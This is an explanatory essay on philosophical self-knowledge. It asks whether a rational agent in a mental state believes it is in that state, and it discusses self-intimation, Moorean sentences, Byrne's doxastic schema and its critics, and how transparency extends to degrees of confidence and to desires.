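# Self-Knowledge of Rational Agents: Does an Agent in a Mental State Believe That It Is in That State?

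## What does it mean to say that an agent knows its own mental states?

Philosophers use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own present mental states, such as believing that the shops are shut, wanting a drink, or having an itch. Knowing one's own height does not count. Since at least Descartes, most philosophers have thought that people know their own minds in a markedly different way from how they know the world around them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), there is little agreement about what the difference is.

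Much of the debate concerns higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own mental states. Anna's belief that it is raining is about the weather, while her belief that she believes it is raining is about her own mind and is therefore higher-order. An agent can have beliefs about the world without believing that it has them. For example, a dog can believe that there is food in its bowl, though it presumably has no concept of belief.

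An adult who reasons well and understands what beliefs and pains are seems a different case. The central question is whether a rational agent in a mental state believes that it is in that state, and if so why. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar raises this question about conscious states in *Introspection and Necessity*. He finds the "why" hard to answer because the link between being in a conscious state and believing that one is in it seems in some way necessary, yet there are plausible arguments that the link does not hold in every possible situation, that rationality does not demand it, and that it is more than a law of nature.

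### Self-intimation and infallibility

People often run together two claims about the mind. With M standing for some mental state, they are:

- *Self-intimation*: if an agent is in M, it believes that it is in M.
- *Infallibility*: if an agent believes that it is in M, it is in M.

Infallibility means that if an agent believes she is in a mental state, she must be in it. Self-intimation reverses the conditional, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out, so that if she is in the state, she must believe she is. Both claims make exceptions impossible, not just rare. Infallibility therefore rules out error about one's own states, while self-intimation rules out ignorance of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* describes how an agent could have either without the other. She might have only a few beliefs about her own mind, all of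 them true, and be in many states she never noticed. Or she might notice every state she was in and also credit herself with some she was not in.

Without restrictions, both claims are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother. Kate also has faith in her therapist's insight into her psychology, and when he tells her that she distrusts her mother, she believes him. He is wrong. Kate now has a false belief about her own attitude, so she is not infallible. She also fails to recognise the trust that she does have, so her trust is not self-intimating. (Strictly, the false belief alone does not establish this, since people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Kate must also lack the belief that she trusts her mother, which is easy enough to imagine.)

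Defenders of infallibility can answer that Kate's mistake came from testimony, and limit their claim to beliefs formed by introspection, the ordinary first-person way of telling what is going on in one's mind. The same answer covers a case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a friend falsely accuses you of being angry and you believe her. But it does not cover a case imagined by the philosopher Paul Churchland, in which torturers press a hot iron to a captured spy's back nineteen times and then, without telling him, use an ice cube. Churchland thought that the spy would at first believe he was in pain. If so, the spy has a false belief that did not come from testimony. One could reply that he really does feel pain for a moment, and it is hard to see what would settle the matter. Still, almost all philosophers and psychologists now reject infallibility, even for introspection.

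The answer about testimony does not help self-intimation, because the problem there is a belief that Kate lacks, and a missing belief has no source to object to. Any restriction on self-intimation must apply to the state or to the agent. David Armstrong's example of a long-distance truck driver shows why some restriction is necessary. After hours on the road at night, the driver "comes to" and realises that he has been steering for miles without being aware of it. He must have seen the road, yet he had no belief that he was seeing it. Roderick Chisholm accordingly limited self-intimation to conscious states on which the agent reflects. Sydney Shoemaker limited it to certain states, chiefly beliefs and desires, in agents able to think of themselves as having them, and allowed that the agent might first have to reflect.

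Kate's case still poses a difficulty if the claim is limited to rational agents. She understands what trust is, she is thinking about the attitude in question, and believing a therapist with a good record is not obviously irrational. A defender of self-intimation might reply that her trust is not conscious at the time, or that a fully rational agent would have noticed more than she did. The philosophy podcast Friction, in *152. Daniel Stoljar*, summarises Stoljar's own "introspection principle" as covering only conscious states and holding only other things being equal. Such qualifications protect the claim from Kate's case, but they also make it harder to test.

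### Moorean sentences

One reason to expect a tie between rationality and higher-order belief comes from an oddity that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s. A Moorean sentence has the form "p, but I don't believe that p", as in "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", and it can be true but is absurd to assert. In Moore's own example, a man says that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but doesn't believe that he did. *Moore's Paradox and the Priority of Belief Thesis* (Williams 2013) traces this example to a 1942 paper. What the man says may be true, because he may have gone and forgotten, and it would be ordinary for someone else to say of him that he went but doesn't believe it.

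Such a sentence is absurd even when someone only thinks it, as John Williams (2007) explains in *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*. Suppose that I believe "p, but I don't believe that p". Anyone who believes two things joined by "but" believes each of them, so I believe that p. That makes the second half of the sentence false. So my believing the sentence makes it false, and I could see this with a little reflection.

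An agent could be in Kate's position with a belief instead of trust. She believes that p but has good, though misleading, evidence that she does not. If she follows her evidence both about p and about whether she believes it, she ends up with the Moorean belief "p, but I do not believe that p." Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent must have a way of telling what it believes other than by such evidence, while others think that the absurdity of Moorean beliefs has a different explanation.

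### Believing and knowing

Some writers define self-intimation in terms of knowledge, so that anyone in the state *knows* that they are in it. This claim is stronger than the one about belief, but the difference between belief and knowledge is smaller here than usual. A belief can ordinarily fall short of knowledge by being false, but an agent who is in a state and believes that it is must be right, so its belief can only lack a proper basis. Suppose Kate's therapist had tossed a coin and told her, correctly this time, that she trusts her mother. If she believed this with nothing else to go on, her belief would be true but would not be knowledge.

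Several philosophers hold only a weaker claim, that anyone in a state of the right kind has justification for believing that they are in it, whether or not they form the belief. Kate might have had this justification all along and let the therapist's opinion override it. The claim about belief is the place to begin because, on the usual view, knowledge requires belief. If rational agents can be in a state without believing that they are in it, they can also be in it without knowing that they are.

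### Sensations, attitudes and judgements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly divides the mental states that people can introspect into conscious experiences, such as pains, itches and visual impressions, and attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. The two groups may overlap, and people may not learn about both in the same way.

Many philosophers think that a sensation is just as it seems: if something feels like an itch, it is an itch. Having an itch and being aware of it may therefore seem hardly separate, though Churchland's spy may be a counterexample. Attitudes, by contrast, involve tendencies. To believe that there is lemonade in the fridge is, at least in part, to tend to go to the fridge when one wants lemonade and to be surprised on finding it empty. Kate's trust in her mother likewise shows in what she confides, what she takes on faith and what she never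 thinks to check. No single feeling contains all that, so she could easily miss her trust if she considered only what was passing through her mind at one moment. Attitudes, unlike sensations, can also be based on reasons, so it makes sense to ask someone for their grounds for believing that the fridge is empty but not for having an itch.

Among the attitudes, we can further distinguish judgement from belief. A judgement is the event of concluding that something is so, while a belief is a lasting state. A belief that someone holds even while not thinking about it is a dispositional belief. Brie Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, distinguishes two kinds. Most Americans have an explicit dispositional belief that Washington, DC is the capital of the United States, which they once learned and can recall when they need to. Most adults would also be said to believe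 that there are no bicycles on the moon, though few have ever considered the question. They would agree at once if asked, without needing new evidence. Gertler calls this an implicit dispositional belief, but leaves open whether it is really a belief.

The proviso about new evidence matters. Someone sitting near a window may be ready to form the belief that it is raining, because one glance would show it, but that does not mean they already believe it.

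An agent's judgements can differ from its dispositional beliefs, the lasting states that guide what it does. A nervous passenger reads the accident figures and sincerely judges that flying is safe, but an hour later he is gripping the armrest and listening to the engines. He knows what he concluded, but it is less clear that he knows what he believes, or even that there is a simple answer. An agent could therefore be very good at reporting its judgements and poor at reporting its dispositional beliefs.

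Higher-order beliefs, like first-order beliefs, can be dispositional, so self-intimation does not require an agent to think constantly about its own mental states. Someone asleep can believe that Washington is the capital and, in the same dispositional way, believe that they believe it.

### Privileged and peculiar access

Philosophers often say that people have "privileged access" to their own minds, a phrase that covers two ideas. Alex Byrne separates them in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). He uses "privileged access" to mean that beliefs about one's own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than beliefs about other people's. He uses "peculiar access" to mean that one has a way of finding out about one's own mental states that one cannot use for anyone else's. For example, I can tell that you have an itch from your scratching, the insect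 bite on your arm or what you say, but I need no such evidence to tell that I have one.

People have privileged access to their own mental states if they judge them better than they judge other people's, even if they judge both badly. In *Introspection and Evidence*, Byrne imagines a beginner at astronomy who often mistakes stars for planets, and so is a poor judge of whether he is seeing a planet. He is probably even worse at judging whether a colleague is seeing one, because her eyes might be shut or her telescope might point somewhere else.

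Neither kind of access entails the other. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, by noticing what they do and say, with the advantage of always being present. On this view, people know themselves better than they know others but have no special method for doing so. Conversely, a method that works only on one's own mind might still be unreliable. Stoljar accepts that self-knowledge is different from other knowledge but denies that it is better.

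Both ideas also leave open whether self-intimation is true. They concern how good an agent's higher-order beliefs are and how the agent forms them, so an agent could have both kinds of access even if it seldom formed such beliefs.

If there is a special method, the traditional guess is that it resembles looking inward, which is what "introspection" literally means. Gareth Evans proposed nearly the reverse in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), and credited Wittgenstein with a similar insight. If someone asks Evans whether he thinks there is going to be a third world war, he must attend, he wrote, to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if the question were simply whether there will be one. He thinks about armies and alliances, and does not search his mind for a belief. Answering "do I believe that p?" by answering "is it the case that p?" is now called the transparency method, because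 one looks through the belief to the part of the world it concerns.

Gertler notes that Evans's "must" is too strong, because a person might instead recall telling a friend that morning that war was close. But most readers find the remark obviously right as a description of what people usually do. It also promises to explain peculiar access without an inner eye. *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA, observes that my view of eastern European politics may settle what I believe about whether war is coming, but it reveals almost nothing about what you believe. The puzzle, which Ram Neta sets out in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, is how evidence about geopolitics could tell people what they believe, when geopolitics is a different subject from the state of their own minds.

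## How can attending to the world tell you what you believe?

Fred Dretske, Alex Byrne and Jordi Fernández each answer the puzzle of transparency. All three hold that people can gain knowledge of their own minds by attending to the world, but they disagree about what the resulting higher-order belief is based on.

### Dretske's inference from awareness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held in 1994 that self-knowledge is a kind of perceptual knowledge, which people can get only by being aware of things that are not mental. He thought that people learn about their own minds somewhat as they learn their weight by looking at a bathroom scale. For example, I am aware of the falling snow and infer that I am thinking that it is snowing. I cannot infer that you are thinking so too, because you may be asleep.

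I can learn my weight from the number on a scale only if I also believe that the scale responds to whoever is standing on it. Dretske's inference needs a background belief too, perhaps that when I am aware of snow in this way, I am thinking that it is snowing. Murat Aydede objected that people may not have such beliefs, or may not be justified in holding them. I could hardly learn this connection from experience, since I would already have to know what I was thinking on each occasion. And a four-year-old who says she thinks it is snowing has probably never considered how her awareness of snow is connected to what she thinks.

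### The doxastic schema

Byrne's account does without the background belief. Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, proposes that people infer that they believe that p from the single premise that p. He takes the pattern from the philosopher André Gallois, who named it the doxastic schema ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"):

> p
>
> Therefore, I believe that p.

As an argument this is terrible. The premise can easily be true and the conclusion false, and in most cases the premise is not even evidence for the conclusion. Gallois himself admitted that it fits no standard pattern of good inference. Byrne's defence depends on what has to be the case when someone actually reasons in this way:

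1. A person infers "I believe that p" from the premise that p.
2. Nobody can infer a conclusion from a premise, as opposed to merely supposing the premise, without believing it.
3. So she believes that p.
4. Her conclusion is that she believes that p, so her conclusion is true.

None of these steps requires p to be true, or her to have any good reason for believing it. Byrne calls the schema "strongly self-verifying" for this reason. He contrasts it with "p, therefore I know that p", which gives a false conclusion whenever the reasoner believes that p without knowing that p. Reasoning takes time, so a person could in principle stop believing the premise before she reached the conclusion, but Byrne thinks we can ignore this because the reasoning has only one step.

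Byrne borrows an example from Gallois in which a fortune-teller tells a man that he will meet a beautiful stranger. The man believes her without good reason, and he will in fact meet nobody. If he infers from "I will meet a beautiful stranger" that he believes he will, his conclusion is true even though his premise is false.

Suppose he also infers from the same premise that his sister believes he will meet a beautiful stranger. His believing the premise does nothing to make this conclusion true. She may think that all fortune-tellers are frauds, or not know that he saw one. The inference would be no better if the prophecy were correct, because she could still not know about it.

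### Why a true conclusion might also be knowledge

A true belief can fall short of knowledge, commonly because it rests on a false premise. In *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, Barnett (2014; final version 2016) gives the example of someone who reads "low" on a barometer and concludes that the pressure is low. She has every reason to trust the barometer, but it is broken. Even if the pressure happens to be low, she does not know that it is. Many philosophers conclude that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from something false. If they are right, the man could not know through the schema that he believes he will meet a stranger, yet it seems obvious that he does know this.

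Byrne instead holds that the belief in cases like the barometer fails to be knowledge because it is not safe, meaning that it could easily have been false. The broken barometer might well have read "low" on a day of high pressure, and its owner would then have been wrong. The man's belief about what he believes is much safer. If the fortune-teller had promised him money instead, he would not have believed in the stranger, but he also would not have had that premise to reason from. He would have concluded, correctly, that he believed he was going to be rich.

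Safety is still not enough for knowledge. Someone who accepts a difficult theorem because he likes the look of it has a belief that could not have been false, but he does not know the theorem. Byrne agrees, and uses safety only to answer objections. His positive case is that the schema describes how people already form beliefs about their beliefs. Since people know what they believe, he thinks we should assume this method gives knowledge unless there is a compelling reason to think it cannot.

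Much then depends on whether people really reason in this way. Evans's remark about a third world war makes it sound plausible, but Barnett warns against relying on such examples. If a stranger asks whether you know how to get to Washington Square Park, you think about streets because she wants directions. If she only wanted to know how much geography you knew, you could say yes without working out the route. Similarly, someone who asks whether you think there will be a war probably wants to talk about war, so how people answer may show little about how they know their own beliefs.

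If people do use the schema, it accounts for both privileged and peculiar access. Byrne explains privileged access by pointing out that people's beliefs about their own beliefs come out true however badly they have judged p, while their beliefs about other people's beliefs depend on evidence that may mislead them. The method is also peculiar to one's own case, because inferring from p that someone else believes p often gives the wrong answer. Byrne counts the account's economy as a further advantage, since it requires only abilities that people need for learning about other things, and no special faculty for detecting mental states.

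Such an account does not make beliefs self-intimating. Byrne writes in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) that the facts people learn about their own minds "could have obtained forever unknown" (quoted in Conlan, Merlo and Wright 2020, *Eyes Directed Outwards*). Someone can believe that the shops are shut without ever going on to conclude "I believe that the shops are shut".

Gallois argued that anyone who never used the schema would have a deeply irrational view of the world. Suppose that yesterday I believed that life was six thousand years old, and that today I come to accept the theory of evolution. If I never attributed the earlier belief to myself, I cannot now recall that I *believed* life was six thousand years old. Gallois thought that I would instead recall that yesterday life *was* six thousand years old, which contradicts what I now believe. Byrne replies that I would not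 recall the old belief at all. An animal without the concept of belief loses its old belief when it changes its mind, and having the concept makes no difference here. A memory that kept presenting rejected beliefs as facts would be useless. Byrne seems right, so Gallois's example does not show that a rational agent has to use the schema.

### Fernández's bypass model

When I look out of the window and see snow falling, my experience leads me to believe that it is snowing. Fernández holds that the same experience can also be my basis for believing that I believe it is snowing. On his account there is no inference, so I do not derive either belief from the other. He calls this the bypass model, because I base the self-ascription on my grounds for the first-order belief, bypassing the belief itself.

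The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Fernández's account of justification is partly internalist and partly externalist. I have access to my grounds, since I can tell that I seem to see snow. But my self-ascription is also warranted because such experiences tend to go with the belief that it is snowing, even if I am unaware of the correlation. Only I can base a belief directly on my own experience. Others have to infer what I believe from my behaviour or from the evidence they see that I have.

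Grounds that tend to go with a belief can sometimes occur without it. On a film set I might see white flakes falling and not believe that it is snowing, because I know the flakes come from a machine. If I ascribed the belief to myself from the experience alone, I would be wrong. The doxastic schema would not mislead me, because I would reject the premise "it is snowing". A defender of the bypass model could reply that my grounds also include my knowledge of the machine, and that together they do not tend to go with the belief.

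Beliefs without grounds are a more serious problem. Conlan and colleagues imagine a mother who is convinced that her son is innocent although someone caught him committing the crime. She can report this belief as readily as other people report theirs. But if all her evidence points to his guilt, it is hard to see which state could be the basis for both her belief and her self-ascription.

Conlan and colleagues use the example of the mother against Byrne. He could say that she reasons from "my son is innocent" to the true conclusion "I believe that my son is innocent". They object that she is not really attending to the world, since she consults only an opinion she already had. This is a fair point about the spirit of Evans's remark, but it is a weaker objection to the schema, which needs only a premise that she believes. People often reason from things they already accept without reviewing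 the evidence.

### Would the inference make sense to the person making it?

*Transparent Self-Knowledge*, Matthew Boyle's companion paper replying to Byrne, argues that the inferential approach faces a basic difficulty. Boyle puts it most bluntly in a passage that Barnett quotes, where he calls the inference "mad". If I ask myself what grounds I have for thinking that I believe that p, a little reflection tells me that the answer "p" is irrelevant. For Boyle, to infer something is to see, or at least seem to see, a connection between premise and conclusion. An inference can therefore leave a person with a lasting belief, because if she later wonders why she holds it, she can find what looks to her like a reason. The man with the fortune-teller would find no such reason, because the fact that he will meet a stranger is no reason to think that he believes he will meet one.

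Barnett shares Boyle's suspicion of the schema but does not think that this argument refutes it. A student might persuade herself, through some silly theory of knowledge, that she has no good reason to believe she has hands, but her belief that she has hands is still justified. At most, then, justification requires that a person would endorse her inference on reflection if she had no mistaken views about what counts as a good reason. Byrne can say that such a person would endorse the inference from p to "I believe that p", because whether p is a good reason for that conclusion is still in dispute.

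Byrne has since questioned the idea that inference involves any awareness of a rational connection. Both sides agree that inference is more than one belief causing another. *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection* (Byrne 2025) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Paul Boghossian. I see Aline, which causes me to believe that I see her. That belief makes me drop my coffee, the coffee stains my shirt, and I come to believe that my shirt is stained. The first belief caused the second, but I did not infer the second from the first. Boyle's view, as Byrne describes it, is that inference also requires some understanding of how the premises bear on the conclusion. On this view, someone who concludes that her keys are in the car, because they are either in her coat or in the car and they are not in her coat, need not have the concept of one thing following from another,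 but she must be able to recognize on reflection that her conclusion follows.

Byrne accepts this for the sake of argument, but denies that it gives her any awareness of the connection when she draws the inference, just as an acorn is a potential tree but "in no sense a tree". Byrne may well be right about awareness, but Boyle's objection need not depend on it. If the woman with the keys does reflect, she will find that her conclusion follows. Someone who reflects on the doxastic schema will find that the premise has nothing to do with the conclusion, unless she also considers that she believes the premise. That consideration is about her own mind, and it already contains the conclusion.

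### Why the schema fails under supposition

People can reason from things that they merely suppose. Valaris, in *Transparency as Inference*, argues that any genuine rule of inference must work for supposed premises as well as believed ones, and that the doxastic schema does not. He compares two people:

- Mary supposes that creationism is true. If it is, life appeared about six thousand years ago. She knows that life did not appear then, so she concludes that creationism is false.
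- Fred also supposes that creationism is true. He applies the doxastic schema and gets "I believe that creationism is true". He knows that he does not believe this, so he too concludes that creationism is false.

Mary's reasoning is fine, but Fred has "refuted" creationism just by noticing that he does not believe it, and he could do the same to anything else he does not believe. Barnett makes the same point with conditionals. We naturally accept "if p, then q" when we can reach q by supposing p. So if the schema worked under supposition, I could accept "if the number of stars is even, then I believe it is even". Accepting every sentence of that form would amount to thinking myself omniscient.

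This demand also applies to reasoning that isn't deductive. A hiker who packs extra water in case the group gets lost has reasoned non-deductively from a supposition. Valaris's explanation is that when Mary draws a conclusion from a premise, what matters from her point of view is whether the premise is true, not her attitude to it. So she should be able to draw the same conclusion while only supposing that the premise is true.

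In an earlier paper, Byrne had compared the doxastic schema with the rule of necessitation in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. The rule allows a logician to write "necessarily p" if she has proved p, but not if she has only assumed it. Otherwise, she could assume that it is raining and conclude that it is necessarily raining. So at least one respectable rule seems to fail under supposition. Valaris answers that the rule applies to p on its own only in systems of logic that don't allow reasoning from suppositions. In systems that do, the premise has to be something like "p is a theorem", and one can suppose that p is a theorem and conclude that p is necessary. Changing the doxastic schema in a similar way would give it the premise "I have concluded that p". This would be a good reason for me to think that I believe that p, but it is a fact about my mind, not about the world.

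Byrne could block Fred's argument by restricting the schema to premises that the reasoner believes, but the schema would then be quite unlike other inferences. The restriction also shows that the schema's reliability comes from the person's believing the premise, which makes "I believe that p" true whether or not the premise is true.

### Barnett's evidential objections

Barnett builds a wider objection on this. A working barometer's reading indicates the pressure, so someone who infers the pressure from the reading will usually be right. Nearly every reliable inference is reliable only because the fact in its premise indicates the fact in its conclusion. The doxastic schema is a rare exception, since moving from "it will rain" to "I believe that it will rain" reliably gives a true belief even though rain does not indicate that I believe it will rain. Barnett holds that an inference, however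 reliable, can justify its conclusion only if the reasoner can reasonably take the *fact* in the premise to show that the conclusion is true.

Stated so generally, the principle is close to a denial of Byrne's view. Barnett says that Byrne and the philosopher David Chalmers both pointed out to him that someone who has already rejected the principle will not be moved by objections that depend on it. He answers that it is easier to reject the principle in the abstract than to reject its consequences.

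One consequence concerns confidence. Suppose that a forecast makes me 70 per cent confident that it will rain, and that rain would almost certainly stop tomorrow's tennis match. I should be roughly 70 per cent confident, or more, that the match is off. If rain were likewise my reason for thinking that I believe it will rain, I should be roughly 70 per cent confident, or more, that I believe it. But I may be almost sure that I do *not* believe it, because I only think it likely. (This assumes that believing something takes more than thinking it likely. Anyone who disagrees can choose a lower figure.)

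Byrne can reply that the schema is only for premises that a person believes outright, and his 2018 book has further rules for other cases. Under one of these, which Conlan and colleagues discuss, people who are badly placed to judge whether p should believe that they do not believe that p. For example, I am nowhere near New Delhi and have seen no Indian news today, so I conclude that I have no belief about whether it is raining there. Unlike the schema, this rule can give a false result, for instance if I have forgotten a conversation with someone in the city. People would then know what they believe more securely than what they do not believe. Conlan and colleagues find this implausible, while Byrne welcomes it. It is not obvious that he is wrong, since people do sometimes discover that they had an opinion after all.

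Another of Barnett's objections concerns the possibility that it will rain but I do not believe that it will. I cannot rule this out before I have formed a view about the weather, but I can once I have concluded that it will rain. I can then rule it out because I have made up my mind, not because it will rain, since rain is part of that possibility.

The way people revise their beliefs suggests the same thing. In another of Barnett's examples, I believe on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, and infer that the tennis match will be cancelled. I also come to believe that I believe it will rain. If the forecast then improves, I give up my belief about the match, because I have lost my reason for it. But I still think that on Monday I believed it would rain. If the coming rain had been my reason for thinking so, I should have given up that belief too.

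### If it is not an inference, what is it?

Conlan and colleagues object that people do not follow Byrne's rule at all, and they think this would defeat his account if correct. In his book he states the rule as "If p, believe that you believe that p". The star Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or does not. Under the rule, we should believe that we believe whichever is true, but we do not, and we feel no pressure to. The obvious response is that the rule applies only when someone has *concluded* that p. Conlan and colleagues answer that she would then have to know what she had concluded before she could follow the rule, and this is the kind of knowledge the rule should explain.

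This objection seems too strong. Byrne's example of an ordinary rule is "If the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door". His Mrs Hudson follows it when she forms that belief because she recognises that the bell is ringing. If it rings while she is out, she forms no belief and does nothing wrong. When she is at home, she needs to hear the bell but does not need to think about having heard it. Similarly, someone might respond to the fact that p without first noting that she has concluded that p.

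It is harder for Byrne to say what kind of rule this is. Conlan and colleagues think that if the step from p to "I believe that p" is an inference, it is irrational, because the person would hold her conclusion for an irrelevant reason. Byrne might reply that people follow the rule without treating p as a reason, but it is unclear how they would do this, since people cannot usually form beliefs at will. If a judge tells jurors to return a guilty verdict if the evidence is strong, they can disobey. They have no such choice if the judge tells them to *believe* that the defendant is guilty if the evidence seems strong, because seeing that the evidence is strong produces the belief. But if p is no evidence that I believe that p, it is unclear why recognising that p should make me believe that I believe it.

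The remaining option is that people tend to move from p to the belief that they believe that p, without inferring it or following a rule. Conlan and colleagues point out that Byrne's explanations of privileged and peculiar access would work just as well on this view. But something has to produce the tendency, and it looks much like the special mechanism for detecting beliefs that Byrne hoped to avoid. Barnett also doubts that the account is as economical as it seems. Even if people apply the schema using only their ordinary reasoning abilities, something must stop them from applying it to suppositions, or from turning 70 per cent confidence that it will rain into 70 per cent confidence that they believe it will rain.

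Valaris tentatively suggests that the tendency belongs to belief itself, so that part of believing that p is being disposed to believe that one believes it. When someone has asked what one believes, judging that p triggers this disposition, and the higher-order belief is then based on the judgement rather than on p. People would still find out what they believe by thinking about the world. But anyone who believed something would already be disposed to believe that they believed it, which Byrne's account does not imply.

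## Which mental states can be known this way?

Evans's example concerned belief, and according to *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025), it is unclear whether he thought the method would work for anything else. But he described a similar procedure for perception, and Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle, quotes him as offering the two together as "a good model of self-knowledge" for other cases. Byrne has tried to extend the model to desires and intentions. Even for belief, there is doubt about whether the method finds beliefs people already have or gives them new ones.

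### Old beliefs and new ones

Suppose a friend phones and asks whether you believe that it is raining. You have not thought about the weather all morning, so you look out of the window, see rain and say yes. Your answer is true by the time you give it, but you had no such belief when she asked. *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman, 2005) raised this difficulty. If you want to know whether you now believe that p, you should not start a new investigation into whether p, because it may give you a belief you did not have.

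Gertler compares the transparency method with a rule for finding out whether your toes are wiggling: try to wiggle them, and if you can, believe that they are wiggling. The rule gives you a true belief, but you can't use it to learn whether your toes were already wiggling. She thinks judging is similar, because considering whether p may lead you to judge that p, so you cannot learn this way whether you already judged it. People who do not believe that p also usually avoid claiming that they do, and the method cannot explain this if using it creates the missing belief.

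One remedy is to use only evidence you already have. This seems to work for implicit dispositional beliefs, such as the belief that there are no bicycles on the moon, because what you already know about the moon and astronauts settles the question. Gertler objects that this is no longer Evans's method, because Evans said he would use "whatever procedure" he has for answering the question whether p, and the usual procedure for answering whether it is raining includes looking out of the window. She compares the restricted method to the situation of a diner facing a mirrored wall, whose companion asks whether she can see in the mirror who is sitting behind her. The diner is thinking about someone behind her but has to look forward, just as you think about the moon but look for your answer inside your own mind.

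This may not count as looking inward, since you can stay away from the window without thinking about your mind. But avoiding new evidence is not enough to keep your beliefs from changing. If someone asks whether you believe that 391 is a prime number, you might work out from school arithmetic that it is 17 times 23. You would then have a new belief without having gathered any new evidence. To prevent this, you would have to avoid drawing new conclusions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that you could do that only if you knew which conclusions you had already drawn, and then you would already know what you believed.

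Byrne replies that he never proposed the method as a way to find out what a person believed earlier. Often a person has already made up her mind. Byrne, for example, can tell that he believes Obama was born in Hawaii just by recalling that Obama was born there, without weighing any evidence. Even when the question prompts a new belief, the person arguably comes to know what she believes *now*. This seems right, and the few seconds between question and answer rarely matter. But she cannot learn from the method whether her belief is a minute old or ten years old.

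Byrne's reply about timing does not help with another of Gertler's cases. Nick's family brought him up to believe that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows that this is a superstition, and if he considers the question, he firmly concludes that spilling salt does not bring bad luck. Yet whenever he spills some, he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. Gertler thinks that he still believes the superstition, because it and his desires together guide what he does. He could discover this by imagining salt falling from a shaker and noticing his dread, but then he would be attending to his own reaction rather than to whether spilling salt is dangerous.

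One could deny that Nick's dread amounts to a belief. Byrne suggested to Gertler that Nick believes salt is harmless. She accepts that he may, but she thinks he also believes the opposite. If he holds both beliefs, Nick correctly identifies one by using the method but doesn't discover the other. His case is therefore a problem for self-intimation, but not for the method's reliability.

Gertler admits that Nick is not ideally rational. Her other character, Lucy, has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder, and on the whole her evidence supports this. When someone asks about their future while she is worried about money, she thinks of his poor prospects and says she doubts they will ever marry. Lucy has given too much weight to whatever came to mind, which an ideally rational agent would not do. But Gertler argues that even an ideally rational agent would have to look inward,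 because she would not yet have a view on every question, and that only an omniscient being could find out what it believed just by looking outward.

### Degrees of confidence

People usually have a rough idea of how confident they are of something. Tang, in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, asks whether they could find this out by answering "How likely is it that p?" If "it's 80 per cent likely" just means "I'm 80 per cent confident", the question is still about the person's mind. So the likelihood has to be objective, and Tang considers several candidates for what it could be.

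He imagines that Ida knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. She is 50 per cent confident that it will land heads, which seems reasonable. But she also knows that the frequency and the objective chance of heads are both either 100 per cent or zero. So she can't learn how confident she is from either of them.

A better candidate is the degree to which her evidence supports p. This gives the right answer for the coin, since Ida's evidence supports heads and tails equally, but the wrong one when people have forgotten their evidence. I may still be 70 per cent confident of something a fairly reliable person told me years ago, even though I have forgotten the conversation and learned nothing relevant since. If I ask how strongly my present evidence supports it, I will not arrive at 70 per cent.

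People can also be unsure what their evidence supports. Callum, a trainee doctor, cannot tell from the test results whether a patient's tumour is benign, and is 50 per cent confident that it is. A senior doctor he trusts looks at the same results and tells him how likely the tumour is to be benign, but because of a noise he cannot tell whether she said "very likely" or "very unlikely". He now thinks the evidence points strongly one way or the other, but he is still 50 per cent confident that the tumour is benign, and he knows this. Callum could try to work out his confidence by averaging the two possibilities, but he would have to weight each by how confident he was of it, so he would already need to know some of his own levels of confidence.

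Tang allows that transparency might work for outright belief but not for degrees of confidence. However, the two are so alike that anyone who holds this view should explain why transparency would work for only one of them.

### Desires

Some philosophers doubt that we could answer "Do I want this?" by answering a question about the world instead. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, thinks they are too pessimistic. If a friend asks whether he wants to go to a distant sushi bar or a nearby Indian restaurant, he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, not about his own mind.

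To find out whether he wants something, Byrne first tries asking "Is this the best option?", but this gives the wrong answers. He might also want to go to the sushi bar, even though he thinks it second best. And dinner might be the best option even if he doesn't want it at all, for instance if his companion is a bore who would take offence at a cancellation and refuse to publish his poetry. So Byrne instead asks "Is this a desirable option?", where "desirable" means something like pleasant or delectable. If the answer is yes, he concludes that he wants it.

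Inferring that you want something from the fact that it is desirable can still go wrong. Byrne imagines lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that the sun is shining and that a bike ride would cheer him up. Cycling is desirable, but he does not want to go, and he knows that he doesn't. He explains this by adding that people do not draw the inference if they believe they intend to do something incompatible that is neither desirable nor better overall. He intends to stay on the sofa and sees little good in it, so he does not conclude that he wants to cycle.

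Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, argues that the exception is too narrow. She thinks that having children in a loving home would be valuable, but she has no desire to have any. She also thinks that the childless life she intends to lead is good in many ways. So the exception does not apply, and if she followed Byrne's rule she would wrongly conclude that she wants children. Byrne could answer that having children, though valuable, does not strike her as delectable. But the closer "desirable" comes to meaning "appealing to me", the less the question of whether something is desirable is about the world.

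Ashwell also objects that someone who sees no reason to stay on the sofa can decide to stay there only if she already knows that she does not want to get up. This objection is less convincing, because people often stay where they are without giving themselves a reason.

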